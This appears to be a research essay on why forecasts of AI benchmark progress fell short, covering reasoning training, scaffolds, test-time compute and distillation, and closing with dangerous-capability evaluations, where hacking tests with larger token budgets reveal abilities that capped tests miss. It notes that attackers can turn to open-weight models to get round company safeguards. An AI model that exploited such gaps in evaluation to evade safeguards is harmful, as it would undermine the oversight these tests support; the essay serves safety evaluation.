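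Even so, some forecasts show signs of carelessness. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would before 2100. The second number can't sensibly be lower than the first. Unlike the tournament, the survey offered no reward for accuracy. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI noticed that people who predicted less than 0.9 on RE-Bench tended to give thin reasons, and one called the forecast a naive guess. The result was 1.13. Others predicted more than 1.82, the highest score the test allows, so carelessness produced errors in both directions.

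The Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain why they underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

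The superforecasters predicted less progress than the experts did on both climate and AI, which made them more accurate than the experts on climate but less accurate on AI. Both groups may have assumed that most technologies improve at a moderate pace, which would make their forecasts too high for slow technologies and too low for fast ones. This would explain the errors in both directions even if the forecasters had no view about base models, but a handful of questions is weak evidence for it.

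### Trends, percentages and the faster pace after 2024

Forecasters often failed to extend trends they could have looked up. The spending forecasts are the clearest example, and some AI Digest respondents based their predictions of Cybench scores on how hard the tasks were. But extending a trend doesn't always help. The trend in MATH scores with model size pointed to about 10% for a model as large as PaLM. Many forecasters of AI companies' revenue assumed that it would double or triple in 2025, as it had before, but it grew 4.8-fold.

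Todd's forecast is the most useful one here because he didn't make the ceiling assumption. In March 2025 he argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolds would all keep working until 2028, and he gave rough figures for the results he expected by the end of 2026. By his own count, about three of those figures were on track and three or four were too low.

In the formal forecasts he made that August, Todd again expected the right kinds of progress but underestimated how much they would add. He predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

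As with FrontierMath, he blames some of this on treating every percentage point as an equal step. His forecast for METR's time horizon supports this explanation. People usually track time horizons in doublings, which makes that mistake harder to make, and his forecast of 6 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 looked on track in October. But most people in the same panel predicted 3 hours, which models reached in April, and misread percentages can't explain that error.

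Todd's other explanation is that he expected the faster pace since 2024 to fall back towards the old one, which was a sensible precaution. Greenblatt had noticed in 2025 that much of the recent growth in time horizons might be a single jump from o3, and he lowered his forecasts for that reason. The ceiling assumption also implies a single jump, because an addition that gives a constant gain raises scores only once. A forecast of a return to the old pace therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster was thinking about reasoning models or just following a rule of thumb about averages.

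Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports that his forecasts have been more accurate since. He also found that AI companies' leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The leaders may have done well partly because they knew which additions their companies were about to release.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

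Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, predicted several of these additions in August 2021, the month Hypermind's contest opened. His essay "What 2026 Looks Like" tells a story for each year from 2022. He explained his reasoning in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He expected that once a model predicted text well, developers would train it to hold a conversation. They would then have it write "notes to self" on the way to an answer, and later combine several copies that call on one another and check each other's work. He called these teams "bureaucracies".

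Kokotajlo wrote that by 2025 making models bigger would no longer be the exciting part, and that researchers would instead run them for longer, in teams, before they answered. That fairly describes reasoning models and agents. His essay weakens the defence that nobody in 2021 could have expected step-by-step reasoning to matter, since he had much the same public evidence as Hypermind's participants. But he didn't estimate how much step-by-step reasoning would add to a mathematics score. Many people also write scenarios, and readers remember the ones that come true. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

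He missed the form of training that mattered most. He expected developers to produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research. He told Collier that he had been thinking too simplistically. His prediction that AI assistants would play video games with their users by 2026 failed because he hadn't worked out the cost. Most games require a model to process many images, and the feature would bring in little revenue. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but new factories ran late and the shortage got worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists two events he predicted too late. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI to first beat people at Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

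Kokotajlo's largest error was about society. He predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, with separate technology for each side. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that his technical predictions mostly held up while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo credits forecasters like him with taking logarithmic trend lines seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. That can't be the whole explanation, because extrapolating the trend line for MATH gave an estimate of 10^35 parameters. Kokotajlo did well on the additions by asking what developers would try next, which he couldn't have learned from a trend line.

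### Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling"

Aschenbrenner made the case for additions most directly. He divided progress into more compute, better algorithms and "unhobbling", meaning the removal of obvious obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. His best evidence is a set of METR results that all used the same base model. GPT-4's base model scored 5% on METR's agent tasks, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and better post-training, tools and scaffolds later raised the score to nearly 40%. He also cites an Epoch AI survey, which found that such techniques typically improve performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would.

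He then estimated what longer reasoning might be worth:

1. GPT-4 could make coherent use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning. A model that could use millions would have about 10,000 times as much test-time compute.
2. In experiments with the board game Hex, about 16 times as much test-time compute made up for a tenfold cut in training compute.
3. If language models behaved the same way, the 10,000-fold increase would be worth about 1,000 times more training compute, very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

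Aschenbrenner thought that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to make this work. OpenAI released o1-preview a few months later. He had worked at OpenAI until that spring, so he may have known more about its plans than most forecasters did.

He overestimated how much each token would accomplish. At his rate of 100 tokens a minute, the 56,000 tokens that o3 used in each attempt at an ARC-AGI puzzle would equal more than nine hours of human thought, yet ARC Prize had paid people about $5 to solve one, which suggests they needed far less time. "A small amount" of reinforcement learning also looks wrong for the best systems, since OpenAI attributed o3's progress to much more of it. He also stated as fact that the typical machine-learning researcher had been even more pessimistic about MATH than the paid forecasters, though Steinhardt had only suspected this.

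His main forecast was that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that companies would by then have something like a drop-in remote worker. That deadline hasn't passed. He warned that progress might stall if developers ran out of training data or if unhobbling went no further than expert chatbots.

Aschenbrenner rejected the belief that GPT-4's scores were anywhere near the limit set by the base model, though he didn't deny that such a limit exists. He wrote that GPT-4 already had most of the raw ability and needed only a few extra skills to use it. Assuming that a model's scores are near its limit distorts a forecast more than assuming that a limit exists.

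### How much the ceiling assumption explains

The share of each gap that people could close without changing the base model gives a rough upper bound. In Meta's buffer overflow challenges, they could close all of it. On ARC-AGI, Greenblatt's program search raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%, closing a little over half of the gap to o3's 75.7% at the cheaper setting.

On MATH, voting's share of the gain depends on whether it is counted first or last. The score of Google's best model rose 41.5 points, from 8.8% to 50.3%, and voting added 16.7 of those points when counted last. Voting on the original PaLM would probably have added only 4 to 7 points, because that model gave right answers too rarely. Voting's share is therefore between about a tenth and two fifths. On the virology test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, had already achieved just over half of o3's lead over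 the experts. Reasoning training, browsing and better base models together account for the rest. Companies haven't disclosed enough to allow even a rough split for the olympiad or FrontierMath.

These shares measure how much the additions contributed, which is the most the ceiling assumption can explain. It probably explains less, since Chollet and Todd both expected additions to matter and their forecasts were still too low. The assumption plausibly explains between a tenth and a half of the error on MATH and ARC-AGI, and most of the error when readers treated an early hacking score as a limit. The rest came from better base models, underestimates of compute, and ordinary mistakes about the pace of progress.

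## Does the base model set a ceiling?

A base model limits what developers can build on it, but the limit is usually far above the model's first answer. Researchers can't measure that limit directly, so they can only sample a model many times, or add something to it, and see how much better it does. Most of these experiments are evidence against the ceiling assumption, though several also found that the same additions achieve more on a better base model.

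### What additions are worth in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared very different additions by converting each into training compute. (This is the survey that Aschenbrenner cited.) Their method has three steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its score with and without the addition.
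2. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the addition would need to reach the higher score.
3. Divide *C′* by *C* to get the compute-equivalent gain.

Toolformer is a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. On other questions Toolformer beat a model trained with only 7 times as much compute, so the tools may have helped less there.

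The survey covers five kinds of addition. Here is one example of each:

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolds | An agent that writes programs | Over 10 | None | 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A trained verifier that rates 100 solutions | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
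| Better fine-tuning data | Explanations written by a larger model | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the additions improved performance as much as increasing training compute at least fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

These gains can be converted into years. Estimates of how fast training compute grows range from 4 times a year, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), to 5 times a year for the largest runs, in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At 4.5 times a year, a gain of *G* is worth

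years = ln(*G*) / ln(4.5)

which comes to 1.1 years for a gain of 5 and 2.0 years for a gain of 20. A forecaster who left out one such addition would be one to two years late on the tests where it helped. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as the Forethought essay estimates, the delay shrinks to between seven and 14 months.

These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. They took most of their examples from papers that introduced a successful technique, usually on a test that suited it. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its instruction-following more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but didn't improve its results on many other language tests. The gains from different techniques can't simply be multiplied together, because nobody knows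 how well they combine or whether they persist as models grow.

Minerva is the extreme case. The survey estimates that its further training on mathematical text improved results on two mathematics tests as much as a more than 67-fold increase in training compute would have, or more than 2,000-fold with majority voting. The further training took about 10% of the original compute, which is not a small amount. The gains are so large partly because size alone helped little with mathematics, so plain models would need far more training compute to match even a modest improvement.

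### Why each further gain costs more

Test-time compute can replace training compute, but people pay for it every time they use the model. The verifier in the table matched the gain from a 26-fold increase in training compute, while making each answer 200 times as expensive. Whether it costs less than more training depends on how many questions people ask.

Suppose a company trained a model with 26 times the compute instead of using the verifier. If it scaled parameters and data equally, the model would have about five times as many parameters and use about five times as much compute per answer. Let *u* be the compute needed to answer all users' questions once with the original model, as a fraction of that model's training compute. Measured in units of that training compute, the verifier approach uses 1 + 200*u* in total and the larger model uses 26 + 5*u*. The totals are equal when *u* is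 about 13%, and above that the larger model uses less. A popular chatbot could easily pass that point, but somebody trying to set a record on a few hundred problems never would. Test-time compute therefore matters more in forecasts of the best score than in forecasts of everyday products.

Toby Ord, a philosopher, argues in the Forethought essay that people are too impressed by these gains. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart with compute on a logarithmic scale, showing accuracy on a school mathematics competition rising in a straight line with both training and test-time compute. This means that each equal step in accuracy required multiplying compute by a constant factor. Ord points out that brute-force methods typically need exponentially more compute for steady gains. Larger base models have the same problem. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments, halving a model's error at predicting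 text took about a million times more compute.

With repeated sampling, the logarithm can come from how widely problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt ranges from nearly certain to one in a million, with equal numbers of problems in each tenfold range, such as one in ten to one in a hundred. Going from one attempt to ten mostly adds solved problems with a chance of around one in ten, and going from ten to a hundred mostly adds those around one in a hundred. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about a sixth of the problems, so accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts.

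On ARC-AGI, Greenblatt's program search gained about 3 points per doubling of programs, or 10 points per tenfold increase. o3 gained about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute between its two settings. Ord is right that this is expensive, but that doesn't make it a ceiling. Scores on a logarithmic curve keep rising as long as somebody pays for the next multiple, and Ord accepts that companies had plenty of room to spend more. A forecaster who expected one jump from test-time compute and then nothing was in effect assuming that budgets would stop growing.

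### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

RLVR may only make a model more likely to give answers it could already reach, in which case the base model sets a limit that RLVR can't pass. The main evidence is Yue and colleagues' finding that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when both get many attempts. They gave models the same prompt before and after RLVR, with no worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. If RLVR had added new abilities, the trained models should have stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

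Training can raise a model's average success rate while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. In an invented example, a model solves one problem on 5% of attempts and another on 2% before training. After training, it solves the first on 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a first attempt rises from 3.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

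Yue and colleagues found several signs that this was happening. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. During one training run, the first-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

They also measured how surprising the trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity:

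perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A model has a perplexity of 3 on a text if it gives every token a probability of one third. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the answers the base model was most likely to write. This suggests that training hadn't introduced a way of reasoning that was new to the base model, but the test covered only two problems.

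The main objection is that many of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. They also proved that rewarding only final answers still favours sound reasoning, as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does.

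But lucky guesses can't explain everything. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes a set of unit tests. They also read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest problems it solved. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems and five of six AIME problems, at least one solution was sound. Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning because there was too much for people to read. They checked some of its verdicts by hand, but the verdicts may still have been biased toward a trained model's style. The trained model's advantage was also less clear on two easier tests, and it did not improve on a fifth, which included many physics problems.

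Another objection is that most of these experiments trained models too briefly. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argued that longer reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Wen and colleagues report that *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning but also some decline on the many-attempt measure.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how both can happen. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it within 256, so training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score. But it can make the model repeat its most common solutions and lose rarer ones. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the first-attempt score on two harder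 tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During the same training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. More problems went from solvable to unsolved, so the average did not show the gain. The researchers then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using a version of the method that penalises wrong answers even when every attempt fails. This raised the 256-attempt score above the base model's on difficult tests.

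That is reasonable evidence that RLVR can extend what a model can solve, but the effect was small. The improved method raised the 256-attempt score by less than half a point on two tests and not at all on a third. On the 2025 AIME, the score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is only three more problems out of 30. A model with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem would fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so some of the "unsolvable" problems may have just been very hard.

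### Results from 2026

Most of the more recent experiments support Yue and colleagues on ordinary RLVR. The first two rows of this table are from Chen, Zheng and colleagues.

| Model and test | First attempt, before and after RLVR | Many attempts, before and after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% (256 attempts) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2025 AIME | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% (256 attempts) |
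| Qwen3-14B | Up 2.1 points | 66.7% → 63.3% (64 attempts) |
| OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% (256 attempts) |

The Qwen3-14B result is from *What Broke & Why* (2026), which concludes that reinforcement learning found essentially no new solvable problems. The OLMo result is from *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), where Bangera and Gupta take the high many-attempt score as proof that the model already knew how to solve the problems. That is true of most of the problems, but the score also rose during training, which is if anything evidence against their claim. Their better evidence is that the model's internal signals distinguished sound steps from planted mistakes about equally well throughout training.

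*Flat-RLVR* (2026) counts gains and losses separately. After standard training, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, but it could solve 5.4% that the base model couldn't. Some of this turnover is probably chance. If a model solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average, and we run two separate sets of 256 attempts, almost half the time one set will include a solution and the other won't.

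Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places where a trained model does better. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model solve AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's first-attempt score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its score to 13.2%.

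The base model could therefore write nearly all of a better solution once something else had made a few choices for it. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models together solved 67.5% of the problems, versus 61.4% for the trained model alone. This method requires running both models at every step, so it is a way to study RLVR rather than a replacement for it.

In most of these experiments, nobody knows exactly what the base models saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training tiny models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Pretraining included only problems with two to ten operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

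On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not the score over 128 attempts. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised the 128-attempt score on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored almost zero. The base model still needed some relevant pretraining. Reinforcement learning carried over to a new kind of story problem when about 1% of the pretraining data included simple examples of it, but not when only 0.1% did.

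This experiment offers the most convincing way to reconcile the two sides. Yue and colleagues mostly tested school mathematics and common programming tasks, which pretraining covers heavily, so RLVR had little new ability to add. RLVR seems to extend what a model can solve when the model practises on problems it can barely solve. The experiment's models had only 100 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, but a much larger experiment points in the same direction. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to a trillion-parameter base model. They describe an early discovery phase, in which the model became able to solve more problems, followed by a long sharpening phase.

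### Why the first attempt matters either way

Forecasters can mostly ignore this dispute because benchmarks usually score a model's first answer. A forecast based on the first answer from DeepSeek-R1's base model would have missed the 62-point gain on the 2024 AIME, even if the base model could have found the same answers in a thousand attempts.

Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer, because errors compound as in LeCun's formula. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies this reasoning to RLVR. If training raises the success rate of each of 100 steps from 90% to 99%, the chance of completing all of them rises from about one in 38,000 to 37%. On long tasks, making existing skills more reliable can therefore amount to gaining a new one.

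The many-attempt score does matter when a good verifier is available. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts can turn rare correct answers into solved problems, so training that removes those answers makes a model less useful for search. Whether a model can succeed once in 10,000 attempts matters for forecasting the next mathematical proof that software can check, but usually not for forecasting scores on an ordinary benchmark.

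### Small models taught by stronger ones

Weak models can learn from stronger ones what they would rarely find by themselves. In distillation, a developer fine-tunes a small model on a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The distilled model stayed well ahead of the base model at every number of attempts they tested, unlike the versions trained by RLVR.

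A little teaching from a stronger model may be enough to raise a base model's ceiling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a method that first finds problems at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, a stronger model provided worked solutions to about 20 of these problems before ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics tests, the method raised the 256-attempt score by an average of 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

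So the limit that Yue and colleagues found has more to do with what a model can discover from its own attempts, and isn't a limit on what a network of that size can do. According to Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek found that RLVR alone worked poorly on a 32-billion-parameter model but that distillation could be very effective. A forecaster who judged small models by their first scores, or even by their best score in a thousand attempts, would have missed how quickly they could improve once a strong teacher existed. But distillation better explains how weaker models catch up than how the best models advance, since somebody has to build the teacher first.

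The base model still makes a difference. Tang and colleagues trained two existing models on the same 100,000 solutions from their trillion-parameter system. Qwen2.5-32B reached 78.4% in mathematics and Llama-3.3-70B reached 74.5%, although Llama has more than twice as many parameters. They also ran the first stage of their reinforcement learning on a base model with 104 billion parameters. It scored 65.3% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 84.2% for the trillion-parameter model. Interconnects compares a base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car. The team can make the car much faster during the season by changing everything else, but a better engine at the start still helps.

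### Scaffolds written by stronger models

A stronger model can also help a weaker one without changing the weaker model's weights. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini to use on tests of theory of mind, the ability to track what other people know, believe and want. Each strong model saw 5% of the questions with their answers and could revise its scaffold any number of times. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full test, most of which the strong model had not seen.

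The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 49% to 91%, and every strong model tested produced some improvement. Two of the four tests offer only two answers per question, so guessing would get half of those questions right. Even so, 42 points is a very large gain from software alone.

Most of the gain came from scaffolds that gave the weak model less to do. They sorted questions by type, did much of the reasoning in ordinary code and forced answers into the right format. Longer reasoning and more samples helped less. On one of the tests, the best scaffolds used fixed rules to produce the answers. The remaining mistakes were mostly on questions the rules couldn't handle, such as what one person thinks another believes about a third.

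People argued after Greenblatt's ARC-AGI result about the same question that arises here, whether this counts as the weak model's ability. The strong model did the hardest reasoning in advance and stored it as a program. A forecast of a benchmark score should include the scaffold's contribution if the rules allow scaffolds. That contribution should count for much less in a forecast of how GPT-5.4-mini would handle an unfamiliar situation, because a scaffold built from examples of four tests may be useless on a fifth.

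### More compute than the model used in training

Reasoning models learn during training how to use test-time compute, but they may not all benefit from more of it than they had in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) gives the example of models trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. Some would stop improving at about 100,000 tokens, while others would keep improving at a million or more. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation.

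To measure it, he takes *N* as the amount of compute per task below which 99% of the training compute was spent, so that a few unusually long tasks don't distort the result. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. The slope, *p*, compares progress beyond *N* with the trend *f* below it:

performance at compute *C* = *f*(*N*) + *p* × [*f*(*C*) − *f*(*N*)]

If the trend predicts 10 more points from the next tenfold increase in compute and the model gains 4, then *p* is 0.4.

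Tillman thinks o1 and DeepSeek-R1 stopped improving near their training limit, and that companies began to overcome this only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Some older models do stop improving when testers give them larger budgets. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, which wrote about 13 million tokens each, may be an example of compute extrapolation, but outsiders can't confirm this without knowing how much compute the agents used per task in training.

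If Tillman is right, a forecaster needs to know whether a model's performance stops at the training limit. If it does, the best score rises mainly when the company trains a new model. If it doesn't, anyone with enough money can raise the score of a model already on sale, and a test at an ordinary budget becomes a poorer guide to the best result.

### GPT-5's smaller training run

GPT-5 is the clearest counterexample to the belief that a model's ability follows its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including programming and search.

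Epoch AI explains this with rough figures. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. For a model like GPT-4.5, that was perhaps $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With the new methods for training reasoning models, developers could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, or $20 million, and still $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied those methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors were catching up.

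GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If compute had grown 5 times a year, it would have increased about 56 times over that period. The runs that used far more compute didn't always produce the best models.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, companies could increase reasoning-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, and each further increase would then require as much compute as a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless companies ran short of good data or suitable training tasks. Forecasts based on training compute may then become more accurate again, provided they count compute for both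 pretraining and reinforcement learning.

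## What this means for dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies usually run these tests shortly before a release and use the results to choose safeguards. People then use the model for months or years, with tools that didn't exist when the testers finished and often with more compute than the testers allowed. A finding that a model can't do something dangerous is therefore also a forecast that later users won't be able to make it do so. That forecast can underestimate the model for the same reasons the benchmark forecasts did.

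The elicitation gap is the amount by which a test understates what a model can do. Part of the gap may exist on the day of the test, as Project Naptime showed with Meta's hacking test. The gap can also grow afterwards, as people write better scaffolds and tokens get cheaper. Testers can shrink the initial gap by working harder, but they can only forecast how much it will grow.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model if it proves more capable than the tests suggested. It can't do either once it publishes the weights or someone steals them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. An attacker who can't get past a company's safeguards may therefore have to wait only about half a year for a comparable model to run on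 their own hardware.

### Hacking tests with 50 million tokens

Testers cap the tokens or turns a model may use, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. For years this did little harm, because most models lost track of their work or got stuck early, and raising the cap mostly made their failed attempts longer.

That began to change with models released in November 2025. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular reran some of their private hacking exercises with much higher limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Software condensed the earlier steps so a model could continue after its context filled up. The newest models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's exercises only when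 the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

In a suite of about 70 exercises, 8% is only five or six exercises. AISI also warns that its samples are too small to determine the true success rates. The general pattern is better supported, because Irregular also found it using different exercises and its own software.

AISI's success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes log₂(25), or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches 20%. That is 15 points above the starting score, or 2.8 doublings:

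2 million × 2^2.8 ≈ 14 million tokens

A test capped at 10 million tokens would give a score of about 17.5%, and the company would conclude that the model was below the threshold.

The number of tokens the model needs to reach 20% depends on the shape of the curve. If each doubling of tokens multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor, instead of adding a constant number of points, the model reaches 20% at about 22 million tokens. Both curves pass through the same two scores, so a tester needs measurements in between to tell which is right. Falling token prices also raise the score an attacker can reach on a fixed budget. On the straight line, halving the price adds 5.4 points with no change to the model.

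### Seven benchmarks

AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* then looked beyond hacking. It tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. It also reused data from two sets of hacking tests, with a partly different group of models.

All six models worked in the same simple ReAct loop, with total budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced its earlier steps with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but software stopped the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row. In half the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at every task under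 each condition.

| Benchmark | Budget in common use (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

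The FrontierMath figure is uncertain. It is based on only 12 problems, so each problem changes the score by more than 8 percentage points, and the gain varied widely between models.

The gains on SWE-bench Pro and HealthBench are equally tiny, but for different reasons. People already test SWE-bench Pro with large budgets, so little gain remained. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a companion account, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. They had no tools on that benchmark and no program they could run to expose a mistake.

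The average HealthBench score did rise, from 0.50 to 0.78, when the researchers split the same total budget across ten separate attempts and counted the best one. On FrontierMath the same change added less than 3 points. A tester could therefore have concluded that compute hardly matters for medical questions by trying only longer attempts, or for mathematics by trying only more attempts.

On FrontierMath, the older models Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped gaining from larger token budgets, while their successors mostly continued to improve. This fits Tillman's idea that companies have only recently achieved compute extrapolation. On the hacking exercises, however, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A tester who saw almost no gain from a larger budget on an older model could have kept the small budget and then underestimated the next model.

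The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the 80% time horizon on hacking exercises from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

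Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. Applying the same increase to AISI's published trend would shorten its doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9, raising annual growth from roughly 6-fold to 17-fold. This conversion is rough because the 4.7-month estimate also covers some earlier models. But a government that based its plans on results from the lower budget would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how quickly they were improving.

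### How large a margin?

Based on their survey of additions, Davidson and colleagues proposed that safety policies include a "safety buffer", under which a company restricts a model that isn't yet dangerous if later improvements would probably make it dangerous. To apply the buffer, a company needs to know how fast such improvements accumulate.

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, attempted an estimate for SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. They started with published compute-equivalent gains and adjusted them to what they thought each addition would bring on an average task. They then estimated a total for each of five kinds of addition. Because additions overlap, they didn't simply multiply the five totals. They ranked them from largest to smallest and gave each a smaller exponent than the one before:

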